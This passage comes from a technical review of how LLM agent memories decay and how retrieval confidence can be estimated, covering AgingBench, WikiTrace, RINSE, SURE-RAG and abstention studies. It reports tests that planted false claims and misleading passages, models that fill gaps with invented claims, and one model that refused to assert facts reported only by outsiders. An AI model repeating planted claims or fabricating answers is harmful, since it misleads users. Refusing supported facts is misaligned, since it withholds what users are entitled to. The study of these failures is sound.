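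3. Let P be the share of answers that are wrong, and |Y| the number of possible answers. Somebody who sees the model's answer needs at most one more bit to learn whether it is right. If it is wrong, they need at most log₂|Y| further bits to learn the right one. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + P × log₂|Y|. This step is known as Fano's inequality.
4. Combining the last two steps gives H − B ≤ 1 + P × log₂|Y|, and so

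P ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

If the memory keeps 4 of the 10 bits, the error rate is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10, or 50%. A memory that gives the right answer half the time and a random wrong one otherwise holds almost exactly 4 bits about the answer, so this minimum can be reached.

The bound is much weaker if B is the size of the memory. A four-bit memory has 16 possible states, so it can produce at most 16 different answers to a given question. If 1,024 answers are equally likely, at least 98% of the replies would be wrong. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether rent counts, the formula gives a minimum error of zero even for an empty memory, although guessing would be wrong half the time. The bound is therefore much less useful for predicting the amount of error than for showing that some error is unavoidable.

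A memory also has to support answers to many possible questions. Twelve unrelated facts of 10 bits each need 120 bits, so a 48-bit memory has an average of 4 bits per fact, and its average error is again at least 50%. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the penalty for not knowing the question in advance as the uncertainty about which question will come, which is only about 3.6 bits for twelve equally likely questions. That seems far too low for unrelated facts, because the memory has to divide its space among all twelve.

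The bound counts "I don't know" as an error, so lost information doesn't have to cause confident mistakes. The bound also applies only to the information the system can reach. An agent that can open an archive or ask the manager can reach more information than the summary contains.

### An archive compared with repeated summaries

Colaco and Lahjouji tested the value of an archive with a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. An agent read a long document in chunks, encountering twelve facts. In one version, it periodically replaced its working memory with a summary. In the other, it kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant one for each question. When asked for all twelve facts at the end, the agent with the archive recalled about 95%, however often compaction took place. The agent with summaries recalled between 33% and 56%.

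This is good evidence for keeping an archive, although a small model probably writes poor summaries and the archive held only one document. Colaco and Lahjouji describe the two methods as having the same average budget, but the archive kept every chunk, so the budgets can match only in the amount of text in the model's context, not in total storage.

They also predict that when an agent repeatedly summarises without keeping the original, its error grows faster than linearly, so that each summary loses more facts than the one before. The experiment doesn't establish this. Recall was lowest with the most frequent summaries, but the agent lost roughly half the facts at every frequency, which could also happen if most of the loss came from the first summary. In the test by Zahn and Chana described earlier, the third round of compaction lost fewer project rules than the second. Error also can't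 exceed 100%, so any acceleration must eventually stop.

### Four kinds of decline in AgingBench

To repair a memory, an operator needs to know what kind of loss has occurred. AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt so far to measure this. A program inserts facts into the first eight sessions of generated conversations. Later sessions add competing facts, such as the same kind of fact about somebody else, and updates to the facts that change. The agent answers questions at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, and another program checks the answers against a key.

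Zhu and colleagues divide the decline into four mechanisms and measure each one separately:

- Compression is the loss of facts as a model writes and rewrites the memory. The measure is the share of facts missing from the memory at session 50.
- Interference is the harm that competitors do. The measure is how far accuracy falls between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in the memory.
- Revision is the failure to keep up with changes. The measure is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.
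- Maintenance is the damage from operations such as replacing the model that writes the memory. The measure is the extra share of facts that disappears, compared with a run without the replacement.

The table shows the losses when GPT-6 Luna was both writer and reader. A negative figure means slightly fewer facts disappeared after the replacement.

| What the memory keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
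|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every exchange, unaltered (plain RAG) | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1% |
| A notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| One summary, rewritten after each session | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| The latest session in full, and a summary of the rest | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

Plain RAG lost nothing from its store, but by session 50 it answered only 62% of the questions about unchanging facts correctly, compared with 87% for the notebook. A memory with recoverable losses can therefore be less accurate in daily use than one that deletes things. However, an operator can still repair plain RAG's failures by improving the search, but can recover a fact that the notebook has dropped only if somebody kept the conversation.

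Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna helped the notebook much more than plain RAG. The notebook's final accuracy rose from 19% to 87%, because the model writes the notebook as well as reading it. Plain RAG's rose only from 58% to 62%, because a stronger model still can't use an entry that retrieval doesn't return. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook lost at most 4% on each of the four measures. The trade-off between keeping everything and rewriting may therefore matter less with newer models, at least over 50 sessions.

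### Tracing an error to its stage

The four measures show what kind of decline has occurred, but an operator also needs to know which part of the system to repair. This is the purpose of the substitution tests introduced earlier. Let A₁ be the accuracy of the unmodified agent, A₂ its accuracy with an ideal search of its own store, and A₃ its accuracy with the original passages. Then

read error = A₂ − A₁

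write error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

The three errors add up to 1 − A₁, the agent's total error. The ideal search returns the answer and its competitors without labeling them, so the reader still has to tell them apart. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues give the reader only the passages with the answer. If accuracy then rises to A₄, the difference A₄ − A₃ is the error from confusing the answer with its competitors, and 1 − A₄ is the error that remains without competitors.

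Some memories go into the prompt whole, without a search step. For these, Zhu and colleagues check whether the answer appears in the memory text. They count an answer missing from the text as a write error and one that is present but overlooked as a read error.

The errors match the places where a copy might remain.

| Error | Where the information is | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read | In the store | Improve the search |
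| Write | In the original conversation if the system kept it, otherwise outside the system or nowhere | Rebuild the entry from the conversation, or ask |
| Use | In front of the reader | Add dates and owners, remove misleading entries, or change the reader |

Zhu and colleagues could always measure write error because they had the full history. An operator whose system deletes old conversations cannot measure or repair that error.

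Use error depends on the surrounding text, and poorly written entries can mislead a reader that also has the right evidence. The reader, GPT-6 Luna, was wrong at most 3% of the time when given only the relevant original passages. When Zhu and colleagues mixed those passages into the text it had received in normal operation, its error at session 50 was 20% with Mem0's entries and 2% with plain RAG's.

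### One wrong answer with two causes

In one of the benchmark's histories, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, connects to ZephyrBank. Someone called Alex has an app, CoinWatch, that connects to StarlingBank. Zhu and colleagues asked seven systems which banking service the user's app connects to, and six answered StarlingBank.

Three of the six, including plain RAG, had a search problem. Plain RAG's search returned both bank names but not the lines that identified CoinWatch as Alex's app. When the ideal search supplied those lines from the same store, the reader answered correctly.

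The other three failures came from how the memories were written. Mem0 had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and no entry connected ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Even an ideal search of Mem0's store led to the wrong answer, but the original conversation led to the right one. Improving the search would therefore fix only three of the six failures.

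In a second case, a recoverable loss became permanent. A user mentioned once, in session 4, that she was loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. GPT-4o-mini recorded the brand in its notebook as a store. From session 12, the agent named a neighbour's favourite brand instead, although the right name was still in the notes. Somebody could have corrected the mistake from the notebook alone until one update, after session 24, deleted 86 notes and left five. After that, the answer remained only in the conversation.

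A memory based on one rewritten summary lost the same brand differently. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved towards the end, and the system cut it off when the summary exceeded its size limit. At three of the four later checkpoints, the reader answered that it didn't have the information, whereas the notebook agent was by then confidently naming other people's brands. An answer that the information is missing can prompt someone to look in the archive, but a plausible wrong brand probably won't. Plain RAG also failed silently in the experiment described earlier.

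### Replacing the model and changing the task

Operators often upgrade the model behind an agent, and this can damage a memory that had been working well. Zhu and colleagues tested this by switching the model that writes to memory at session 30, while keeping the existing store and the reader the same. When GPT-4o-mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost an extra 18% of the facts. When Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, the notebook kept 21% more than it would have without the change.

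Upgrading to a newer model can lose stored facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Haiku 4.5 in the system that keeps the latest session and a summary, a further 64% of the facts were lost. Memories that agents search lost at most 3%. Results for the rewriting systems varied widely between histories, so the exact figures are uncertain. Operators can easily reduce the risk by copying the store before an upgrade, so that they can restore it and let the old model continue.

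Accuracy also fell when Zhu and colleagues asked for the same facts indirectly. For example, the user asks for an email to "my current nutritionist" about adjusting a meal plan, rather than asking "Who is my current nutritionist?" In systems with a search step, the extra errors came mainly from retrieval, because the agent had to work out what to look up. When memories were placed whole in the prompt, the name was more often still there, but the model overlooked it while writing the email. Much of this loss is therefore recoverable without changing the store. An agent might list the facts a task depends on and search for each one by name before it starts.

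Some questions remain difficult even when nothing is missing. In a longer test of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna could see the full history and was asked how many values a fact had taken. Its accuracy was 92% when there were six values, but only 6% when there were thirty. Plain RAG fell from 69% to zero over the same range. Zhu and colleagues suggest recording such values explicitly and updating them as new information arrives. If the system has kept the raw record, a program can also count the changes afterwards.

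AgingBench's synthetic histories are harder on a memory system than many real histories would be. The answer to most of its questions is a name or a number. An audit flagged 3.7% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, which is too few to explain the large differences between systems. The main comparison doesn't include the strongest models of 2026.

### Searching again and rebuilding

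Searching again is the easiest repair. The agent can use different words, drop a filter, switch to keyword search, or look up a name that appeared in the first results. In the StarlingBank case, a second search for "CoinWatch" might well have shown that the app was Alex's. The agent was allowed five searches but stopped after one, probably because the first results seemed to answer the question.

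If the entry itself is faulty, the system has to rebuild it from the raw record. Jarmak describes a design in which one component only adds to a permanent source record. A second component reads that record for a stated purpose and writes the derived entries, each with its provenance and the version of the extraction method and schema that produced it. If the office later adds a field for exceptions to its budget schema, the system can reprocess the January and June messages to fill it in. A system that rewrites its entries in place can't do this, because it no longer has the sentence about rent.

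A rebuild should start from raw records, not the latest summary, because working from an inaccurate summary produces, as Jarmak warns, "a cleaner version of the same error". Even then, processing months of conversation again takes many model calls, and the same model with the same instructions may drop the same details. A new method can also spoil entries that were right before, so it is sensible to keep the old entries until the new ones pass a test made of questions with known answers.

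### Following evidence links

An agent can also check a single entry when it needs it, without rebuilding the store. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system in which a model writes up to three lessons per attempt and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to this explanation and to the unaltered record of the agent's actions and observations from that attempt.

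When a new task begins, the agent sees all the lessons. It is instructed to open the linked evidence if an action fails, or if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. In one household simulation, another memory system gave the agent the lesson that a task ended once an object was beside a lit lamp. The agent followed it and failed a task that it could solve without memory. The record behind the lesson contradicted it, so a link to that record would have given the agent a chance to notice the mistake.

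Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the rest. The most common fault in the items was that they were wrong.

They then tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. "Regression" in the table means the share of failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory.

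| What the agent has | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% on a rerun |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% shows that the agent sometimes failed tasks it usually solved even without any memory, so memory did not cause all the regressions in the other two figures. Both kinds of memory reduced these failures, and links to evidence reduced them further, on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Among the failures that the judge examined, lessons that were wrong or didn't apply caused 26 with lessons only and 13 with WikiTrace.

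Some of the improvement could come from a more cautious prompt rather than access to evidence, because the agent given only lessons was also not instructed to check them. In the three text-based simulations, WikiTrace scored higher than lessons alone even in runs where the agent never opened the evidence. Its lead was larger in runs where the agent did open the evidence, but the agent chose when to look, and it looked more often on hard tasks.

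WikiTrace also doesn't repair the memory. Its files are read-only during a task, so an agent that discovers a false lesson can ignore it, but the next agent will find the same lesson there. A purchasing assistant would need to write the correction to memory and then withdraw whatever depended on the false entry.

### What raw records cost

Storing the text takes little space. A full history from AgingBench's main tests is roughly half a megabyte. Rereading it is more demanding, because the model has to process every retrieved token as though it were new. Chai and colleagues avoid this reprocessing by saving the internal state that the model computed when it first read the text, and loading the relevant parts later. On long software-engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 43.8% with summaries alone to 48.4%.

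The saved state takes up far more space than the text, and the prototype goes back to summarising older history when its storage is full. A different model generally can't use the saved state, so an operator who expects to upgrade the model should keep the text as well.

A large archive also makes searching harder because of the crowding described earlier, so it is usually better to leave it out of everyday searches. The assistant can answer from a smaller set of current entries and open the archive only to follow an entry's provenance link or when a search of those entries fails.

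Privacy is the strongest reason not to keep everything. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and in many circumstances gives people the right to have their data erased. An archive of every conversation will contain personal details that nobody needs, and some that people mentioned only in passing. Security is another reason. Colaco and Lahjouji note that keeping old versions of an agent's memory makes it possible to roll back an attack, but can also leave text that the attacker planted available for later retrieval.

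Deleting a message doesn't remove the facts a model has already extracted from it, so an erasure request has to cover summaries, lessons and backups too. Provenance links help here, as they do with false entries, by showing which entries were derived from the deleted message.

An office could keep raw messages for a limited period and check the entries derived from them during that time. For example, before the June message expires, the assistant could ask the manager to confirm that the stored limit and its exceptions are complete. If the office may lawfully keep the derived entry after the message is gone, the entry should record that its source no longer exists. Anyone who later doubts the rent exception will then know to ask a person rather than search the archive.

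## How a system can estimate whether to trust what it retrieved

A system can repair a memory, or avoid relying on it, only if it has some sign that the memory is wrong. Search scores rarely provide one, because they measure only how closely an entry resembles the query. A query about the office's budget limit might score 0.91 against both the January entry of 40,000 euros and the June entry of 25,000 (invented figures). Neither score means that the entry has a 91% chance of being right. An operator could convert scores into probabilities by recording how often entries with a given score turn out to be right, but the two limits would still get the same probability, even though one is obsolete.

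The same problem arises in fields where mistakes are more serious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, give the examples of an outdated drug reference and of New York case law cited in a legal consultation about California. Both would closely match the topic of the question.

### Four questions about the results

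| Question | How the desk order could fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item relevant? | The search returns a chat about the colour of the desks | Comparing the item with the question |
| Are the items sufficient? | The search returns the June limit but misses the note that furniture counts towards the budget | Comparing all the items together with everything the question requires |
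| Is the item current? | The search returns only the January limit | A date, a later entry or a source outside the store |
| Is the item correct? | The entry gives the June limit as 52,000 euros because a model misread the message | The raw record, or the manager |

A judge that sees only the question and the retrieved text can assess relevance and sufficiency. It usually can't tell whether an entry is current or correct, because the text of an obsolete or misread entry looks like any other.

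A system's retrieval confidence is its estimate of the probability that what it retrieved is correct, current and sufficient for its intended use. Suppose it retrieves a budget limit that someone confirmed six months ago, and the retrieved items have a 90% chance of being sufficient. At the illustrative rate of change used earlier, the limit has a 74% chance of still applying. If 95% of such entries match their source and the three probabilities are independent, the retrieval confidence is 0.90 × 0.74 × 0.95, or 63%, so a system that reported only the 90% would be far too confident.

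### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with observed accuracy, so that claims given 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

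Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. For example, a system might give 60 answers at 90% confidence and get 80% of them right, and give 40 answers at 60% confidence and get 55% right. Its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

To be useful, an estimate has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. A system that is right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 75% for every answer, but nobody could use that figure to decide which answers to check.

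Coverage and selective risk measure this second quality. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system makes 25 errors when it answers all 100 questions in a test, but only 7 when it answers just the 70 it trusts most. In the second case, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 7/70, or 10%. Declining the other 30 questions avoids 18 errors but loses 12 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the system would have done with those answers.

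### What each signal can detect

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best scores | A competitor close to the top result | A wrong entry that has no competitor |
| Agreement among the items | Conflicting versions of a fact | Several copies of the same mistake |
| Age and source | Facts that have probably changed, and claims from outsiders | A recent mistake from a trusted source |
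| A separate sufficiency judge | A missing part of the answer | A false or outdated entry that answers the question |
| The model's stated confidence | Some questions that the model finds hard | Wrong evidence that reads well |
| Confidence saved when the entry was written | Entries that a model inferred from thin evidence | Anything that changed later |

A small gap between the two best scores suggests that the entries conflict, as the two budget limits do, but two entries that repeat the same true fact also score alike. If the June message was never stored, the January limit may lead by a wide margin, so the gap would be most reassuring when the agent has no way to discover the mistake.

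Agreement among the retrieved items is more informative. The controller that Zhang and colleagues designed sits between the search and the reader, and calculates a reliability score:

R = s × (1 − φ)²

Here s is the average similarity between pairs of relevant memories and φ is the share of pairs that conflict. With three memories, an average similarity of 0.8 and one conflicting pair, R is 0.8 × (2/3)², or about 0.36. If no pairs conflicted, R would be 0.8. The controller combines R with the relevance of the memories and how risky the topic is, then chooses one of four actions, ranging from full use of the memories to opting out.

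Zhang and colleagues tested the controller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a memory store that held both the correct answers and the misconceptions. The model gave false answers to 53.0% of the questions with ordinary retrieval, 23.0% with no memory and 23.3% with the controller. By this measure, the controller removed the harm of a contradictory memory but didn't make having a memory better than having none. The controller finds conflicts by checking for negations, opposing yes-or-no answers and antonyms. It would probably miss the conflict between 40,000 and 25,000 euros, and the close similarity of the two sentences would raise R.

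Agreement among retrieved items is weak evidence that they are correct when they share a source. If a model misreads the June limit as 52,000 euros and stores it, and the assistant repeats that figure in a plan and two summaries, four entries will agree on the wrong figure. A system should therefore count independent sources rather than entries, which it can do only if each entry records where its information came from.

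Provenance also lets a system treat a supplier's claim differently from the manager's. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested this by planting false claims in emails that invented users received from outsiders. A memory that recorded who made each claim never led the model to assert a false one as fact, in three attempts at each of 14 test questions. A full transcript of the messages did equally well. Two memories whose contents had been rewritten as plain statements each failed on two of the 14 questions. With so few questions, even the perfect results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. In a separate test, labeling a claim "unconfirmed" didn't stop the model from asserting it.

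A system that distrusts outsiders will sometimes reject true information. While checking the benchmark, Spencer gave a model all of the messages and asked it every question. The model failed on five of the 220 questions. Spencer attributes these failures to the model's refusal to assert facts that only an outsider, such as a relative, had reported.

An agent can also state its own confidence, but this signal has performed poorly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that, across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence in the later steps. For example, an agent that always reports 70% confidence, but is right 80% of the time in the first half of a run and 60% in the second half,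 appears perfectly calibrated because its average accuracy is 70%.

### Judges of sufficiency

A sufficiency judge is a separate model or program that checks whether the retrieved items contain enough information to answer the question. The three judges in this table differ mainly in whether they need a proposed answer as input.

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Context | The question and the retrieved passages | "Sufficient" or "insufficient" |
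| RINSE | The question and the retrieved passages | A score for ranking sets of passages |
| SURE-RAG | The question, a proposed answer and the retrieved passages | "Supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and a score |

*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) introduced a check in which a language model decides whether a diligent reader could answer the question from the retrieved passages alone. Joren and colleagues found that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones, as reported in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026). On-topic material that lacks the answer can therefore be much worse than no material. The check labels passages only as sufficient or insufficient, so passages that answer two parts of a three-part question get the same label as passages that answer none.

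RINSE, which Chen and colleagues designed, replaces the large judge with three small components:

1. A coverage component splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for the best match to each one in the passages. A question about desks and a budget limit would score low if no passage mentioned a limit.
2. An answer component checks whether any passage contains a phrase that a question-answering model prefers to the option "no answer".
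3. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and the five best passages together. RINSE doesn't ask it for a verdict. Instead, it measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient passages produced in training.

The final score is the sum

s = Σ (h_r − c_r(n) − μ_r) / σ_r

where h_r is the raw score from component r. The correction c_r(n) is the score expected for a set of n passages, which is necessary because raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages. Dividing by the standard deviation σ_r, after subtracting the average μ_r, puts the three components on the same scale.

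Chen and colleagues tested how often each method scored a sufficient set of passages above a matching insufficient one. Guessing would get 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best of ten earlier methods and 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna with the prompt from *Sufficient Context*. On passages from real searches, RINSE and GPT-6 Luna were close, at 0.813 and 0.800.

GPT-6 Luna gave both sets the same label in 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a success in its score. If 40% of pairs were ties, a score of 0.784 would mean that it ranked about 97% of the other pairs correctly. It therefore seldom ranked a pair in the wrong order, but in every tie it misjudged one of the two sets.

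Methods that read a generated answer did worst on NeoQA, a dataset of invented news that no model could have learned in training. Four of them scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than guessing. One of the four, P(True), asks a model for the probability that its own answer is true. All four used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better. But an agent's private memories resemble invented news, because the model has no other knowledge to check them against.

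RINSE worked less well as a gate that decides whether to call the model at all. Chen and colleagues told twelve models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. On average, the models answered 63.6% of the questions with insufficient passages. Adding RINSE as a gate reduced this to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of properly supported questions that received an answer, from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so it is a fast first filter, but about 80% of the answers it was meant to prevent still got through.

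SURE-RAG checks an answer after a model has proposed it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, first use a small model to estimate, for each passage, the probabilities that it supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. Taking the most supportive passage alone would be risky when the answer needs two facts and the search found only one. Averaging over the passages has the opposite fault, because four irrelevant passages can drown out one clear refutation. SURE-RAG therefore passes several summary figures to a simple classifier, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. It then calculates

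s = P(supported) − β × u

where u measures uncertainty and β sets how heavily to penalise it. The system gives the answer only if the label is "supported" and s reaches a threshold.

On a benchmark of questions that need more than one fact, SURE-RAG scored 0.91 and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance across the three labels. Part of SURE-RAG's lead may come from search scores that reflect how Qiu and colleagues built the benchmark, since removing them lowered its result from 0.90 (before calibration) to 0.84.

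At 30% coverage, SURE-RAG's selective risk was 16.4%, compared with 25.9% for averaging over passages. At 70% coverage, SURE-RAG no longer had an advantage, with a risk of 54.6% compared with 53.5%. But the comparison at 70% is hardly a fair test, because no more than about 38% of the test cases were supported, judging by the score of a baseline that always chose the most common label. Even a perfect system would have had a risk of at least 45% if it had to answer 70% of the questions.

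Qiu and colleagues also show that better calibration doesn't necessarily lower selective risk. Adjusting the probabilities cut the calibration error from 0.030 to 0.020, but the risk at 30% coverage stayed almost the same, at 16.7%.

All three judges would accept the January budget limit if it were the only limit retrieved, because it answers the question. SURE-RAG might detect the conflict if the June limit were also retrieved, since one passage would support the answer of 40,000 euros and another would refute it.

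### Confidence saved when the entry was written

The best time to judge how well a source supports a derived entry is when the model writes the entry, because the source is still in view. A system can save that judgement with the entry, so that a guess such as "To do: order chairs" has lower confidence than a limit the manager stated outright.

Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, tested this with 100 synthetic people and a memory system that Meta uses. Language models extracted 4,715 statements about these people from their existing content, each with a category and a confidence score. A judge model then checked every statement against its source and found support for 77.9% of those about values and beliefs and 96.2% of the rest. Values are harder to infer because behaviour is weak evidence for them. For example, posts about cycling to work show that someone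 cycles, but not whether the reason is to save money or to protect the environment.

For statements about values, the saved confidence scores helped indicate whether the source supported a statement. The source supported about 59% of those with the lowest scores and about 90% of those with the highest. Owolabi and colleagues compared three rules for deciding what to store.

| Rule | Stored statements that the source supports | Important source facts covered (estimate) | Statements stored |
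|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 92.2% | 85.3% | 100% |
| One confidence threshold for all categories | 93.8% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| A threshold for values and beliefs only | 96.0% | 83.3% | 80.3% |

The threshold for values did best, but this reflects how unreliable the category was more than how useful the confidence scores were. The rule discarded 19.7% of all statements, and statements about values made up only 21.5%, so it must have discarded about nine in ten of them. Discarding all of them would have left 96.2% of the stored statements supported, slightly more than the rule achieved. A designer could get most of the benefit by not storing guesses about people's beliefs.

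The size of the gap between categories also depends on the judge. In a sample of 954 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84% of those about values and GPT-5 for only 62%, while both found support for about 96% of the other statements.

A saved confidence score measures how well an entry matched its source when the entry was written, so it doesn't fall when the facts later change. A limit recorded in January would keep its high score even after the limit was cut in June. A system that uses these scores therefore has to combine them with the entry's age and how quickly facts of that kind change.

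### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

To act on a confidence score, a system needs a threshold below which it declines to answer or asks for help. The operator can set one in four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in designing or training the score.
2. Run the system on all of them, and record each score and whether the answer was right.
3. Calculate the coverage and selective risk for each possible threshold, and choose the one with the highest coverage whose risk is acceptable.
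4. Check that threshold on another set of questions, because the best result among many thresholds is partly luck.

The questions used to test a threshold should differ in substance, not only in wording, from those used to set it. Owolabi and colleagues split their data by person, so they never used statements about the same person for both. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the risk precisely. With 7 errors in 70 answers, the measured risk is 10%, but the true risk could plausibly be between about 5% and 19%.

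A threshold can stop working when the store goes out of date, even if the scoring method and the software stay the same. Suppose a system answers questions about many departments' budget limits, and its operator chooses a threshold at which 90% of the answers are right. Six months later, at the rate used earlier, 26% of the limits have changed, but nobody has updated the store. The scores and coverage don't change, because the questions and entries are the same. But accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.74, or 67%, and selective risk rises from 10% to 33%.

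Growth can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues first fitted RINSE's correction for the number of passages on sets of at most 22, and it scored 0.673 on NeoQA, where some sets have 120. They raised the score to 0.773 by extending the correction to larger sets and changing how they trained one component. The memory itself can also behave differently after a few weeks. One system that Spencer tested, which kept its memory within a fixed size, correctly answered 96% of questions about the earliest events in week three but only 72% in week nine.

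A fitted score may also fail on a new kind of material. When Qiu and colleagues applied SURE-RAG to HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, it scored 0.33 at identifying unsafe ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.74. The answers were longer and the labels had a different meaning, so this was a much bigger change than a few months of ordinary use would bring. No experiment described here tracked one threshold as a store aged. The sensible precaution is to repeat the measurement with new questions at intervals, and whenever the operator changes the embedding model, the reader or the way the system writes entries.

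### Do models report that their memory has failed?

Many of these methods would be unnecessary if the model said when its memory had failed. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became a passage about Anne Archer. The other four passages didn't mention the answer. The table gives the share of questions that the models answered.

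| Method | Evidence missing | Evidence misleading | Evidence good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 0–27% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 0–1% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Instruction to reason about the evidence first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's answer without passages | 0–1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check for passages that contradict the model's answer without passages | 0–1% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

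With an instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions with misleading evidence. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first helped little. Comparing the answer with the model's answer without any passages blocked many more wrong answers, but it also blocked most of the correct ones.

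The model has little chance of success in the misleading condition, because nothing in the five passages contradicts the planted answer and the instructions limit it to those passages. A careful person who had never heard of Tami Lynn would make the same mistake. The models' own knowledge was little help, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. The result therefore reflects a lack of information at least as much as poor judgement.

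The two comparison methods depend on the model already knowing something about the answer. With a private fact such as the office's budget limit, the model would have no knowledge of its own to compare with what it retrieved. In a similar case in Setiawan's results, one model declined to answer 95% of one dataset's questions when given no passages. On that dataset, the comparison reduced how often the model answered when given misleading evidence only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

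Missing evidence can be hard to detect. The twelve models that Chen and colleagues tested had a similar instruction, but they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient. The kind of gap probably explains much of the difference from Setiawan's results. Setiawan removed every passage with the answer, while Chen and colleagues often removed only one of several necessary facts or asked a question that the passage only seemed to answer. A model that finds nothing about a budget has an obvious reason to stop, but one that finds the June limit without the note that furniture counts towards it can produce a seemingly complete answer without detecting the gap.

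The wording of the instructions also makes a large difference. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions and supplied reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled 71% of the gaps with claims of its own. When the prompt also told it to answer only from the material and point out what was missing, it filled none. The same instruction cut the rate for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 90% to 6%.

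The instruction was less effective at preventing exaggeration. For instance, when the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, a model might answer a question about using one with a flat "no". The rate of such additions in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers was 2% when it judged them itself and 17% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. The test had only 30 cases, all written by Mohammadi, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast. In the Knowledge Objects test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise reported that numbers were missing when asked for them directly, but replaced lost project rules with common defaults.

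*Ground Truth First* shows the errors that occur in a complete memory system. Spencer first had a program generate each user's facts and the dates on which they were true, then had a language model write chats and emails that mention them. The correct answers therefore come from the program rather than from someone's reading of the conversations. In the longer test, six users had nine weeks of history, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions using different memory systems.

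The most accurate system combined a full store that recorded each entry's source with a short summary that a model maintained. It made 132 errors in 972 answers. Of these errors, 124 (93.9%) were specific wrong answers, and the other eight were abstentions. Plain embedding search made 263 errors, of which 62.7% were specific wrong answers.

The better memory gave a specific wrong answer to 12.8% of all the questions, compared with 17.0% for embedding search, so it didn't mislead people more often. With a stricter second judge, the rate was 23% to 24% for all four memory systems. That judge still classed 85.4% of the best system's errors as specific wrong answers, a larger share than for any other system.

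Better retrieval probably removes the most noticeable failures first. When a search returns nothing useful, the model may say so, and a good memory makes such searches rare. The remaining errors would then come mostly from plausible but wrong material, so operators who improve a memory can expect fewer errors, but also that the model will flag a smaller share of them. The many silent errors in AgingBench's histories are consistent with this. Spencer distributes a software library based on the winning design, and the users are synthetic, so independent tests would be useful.

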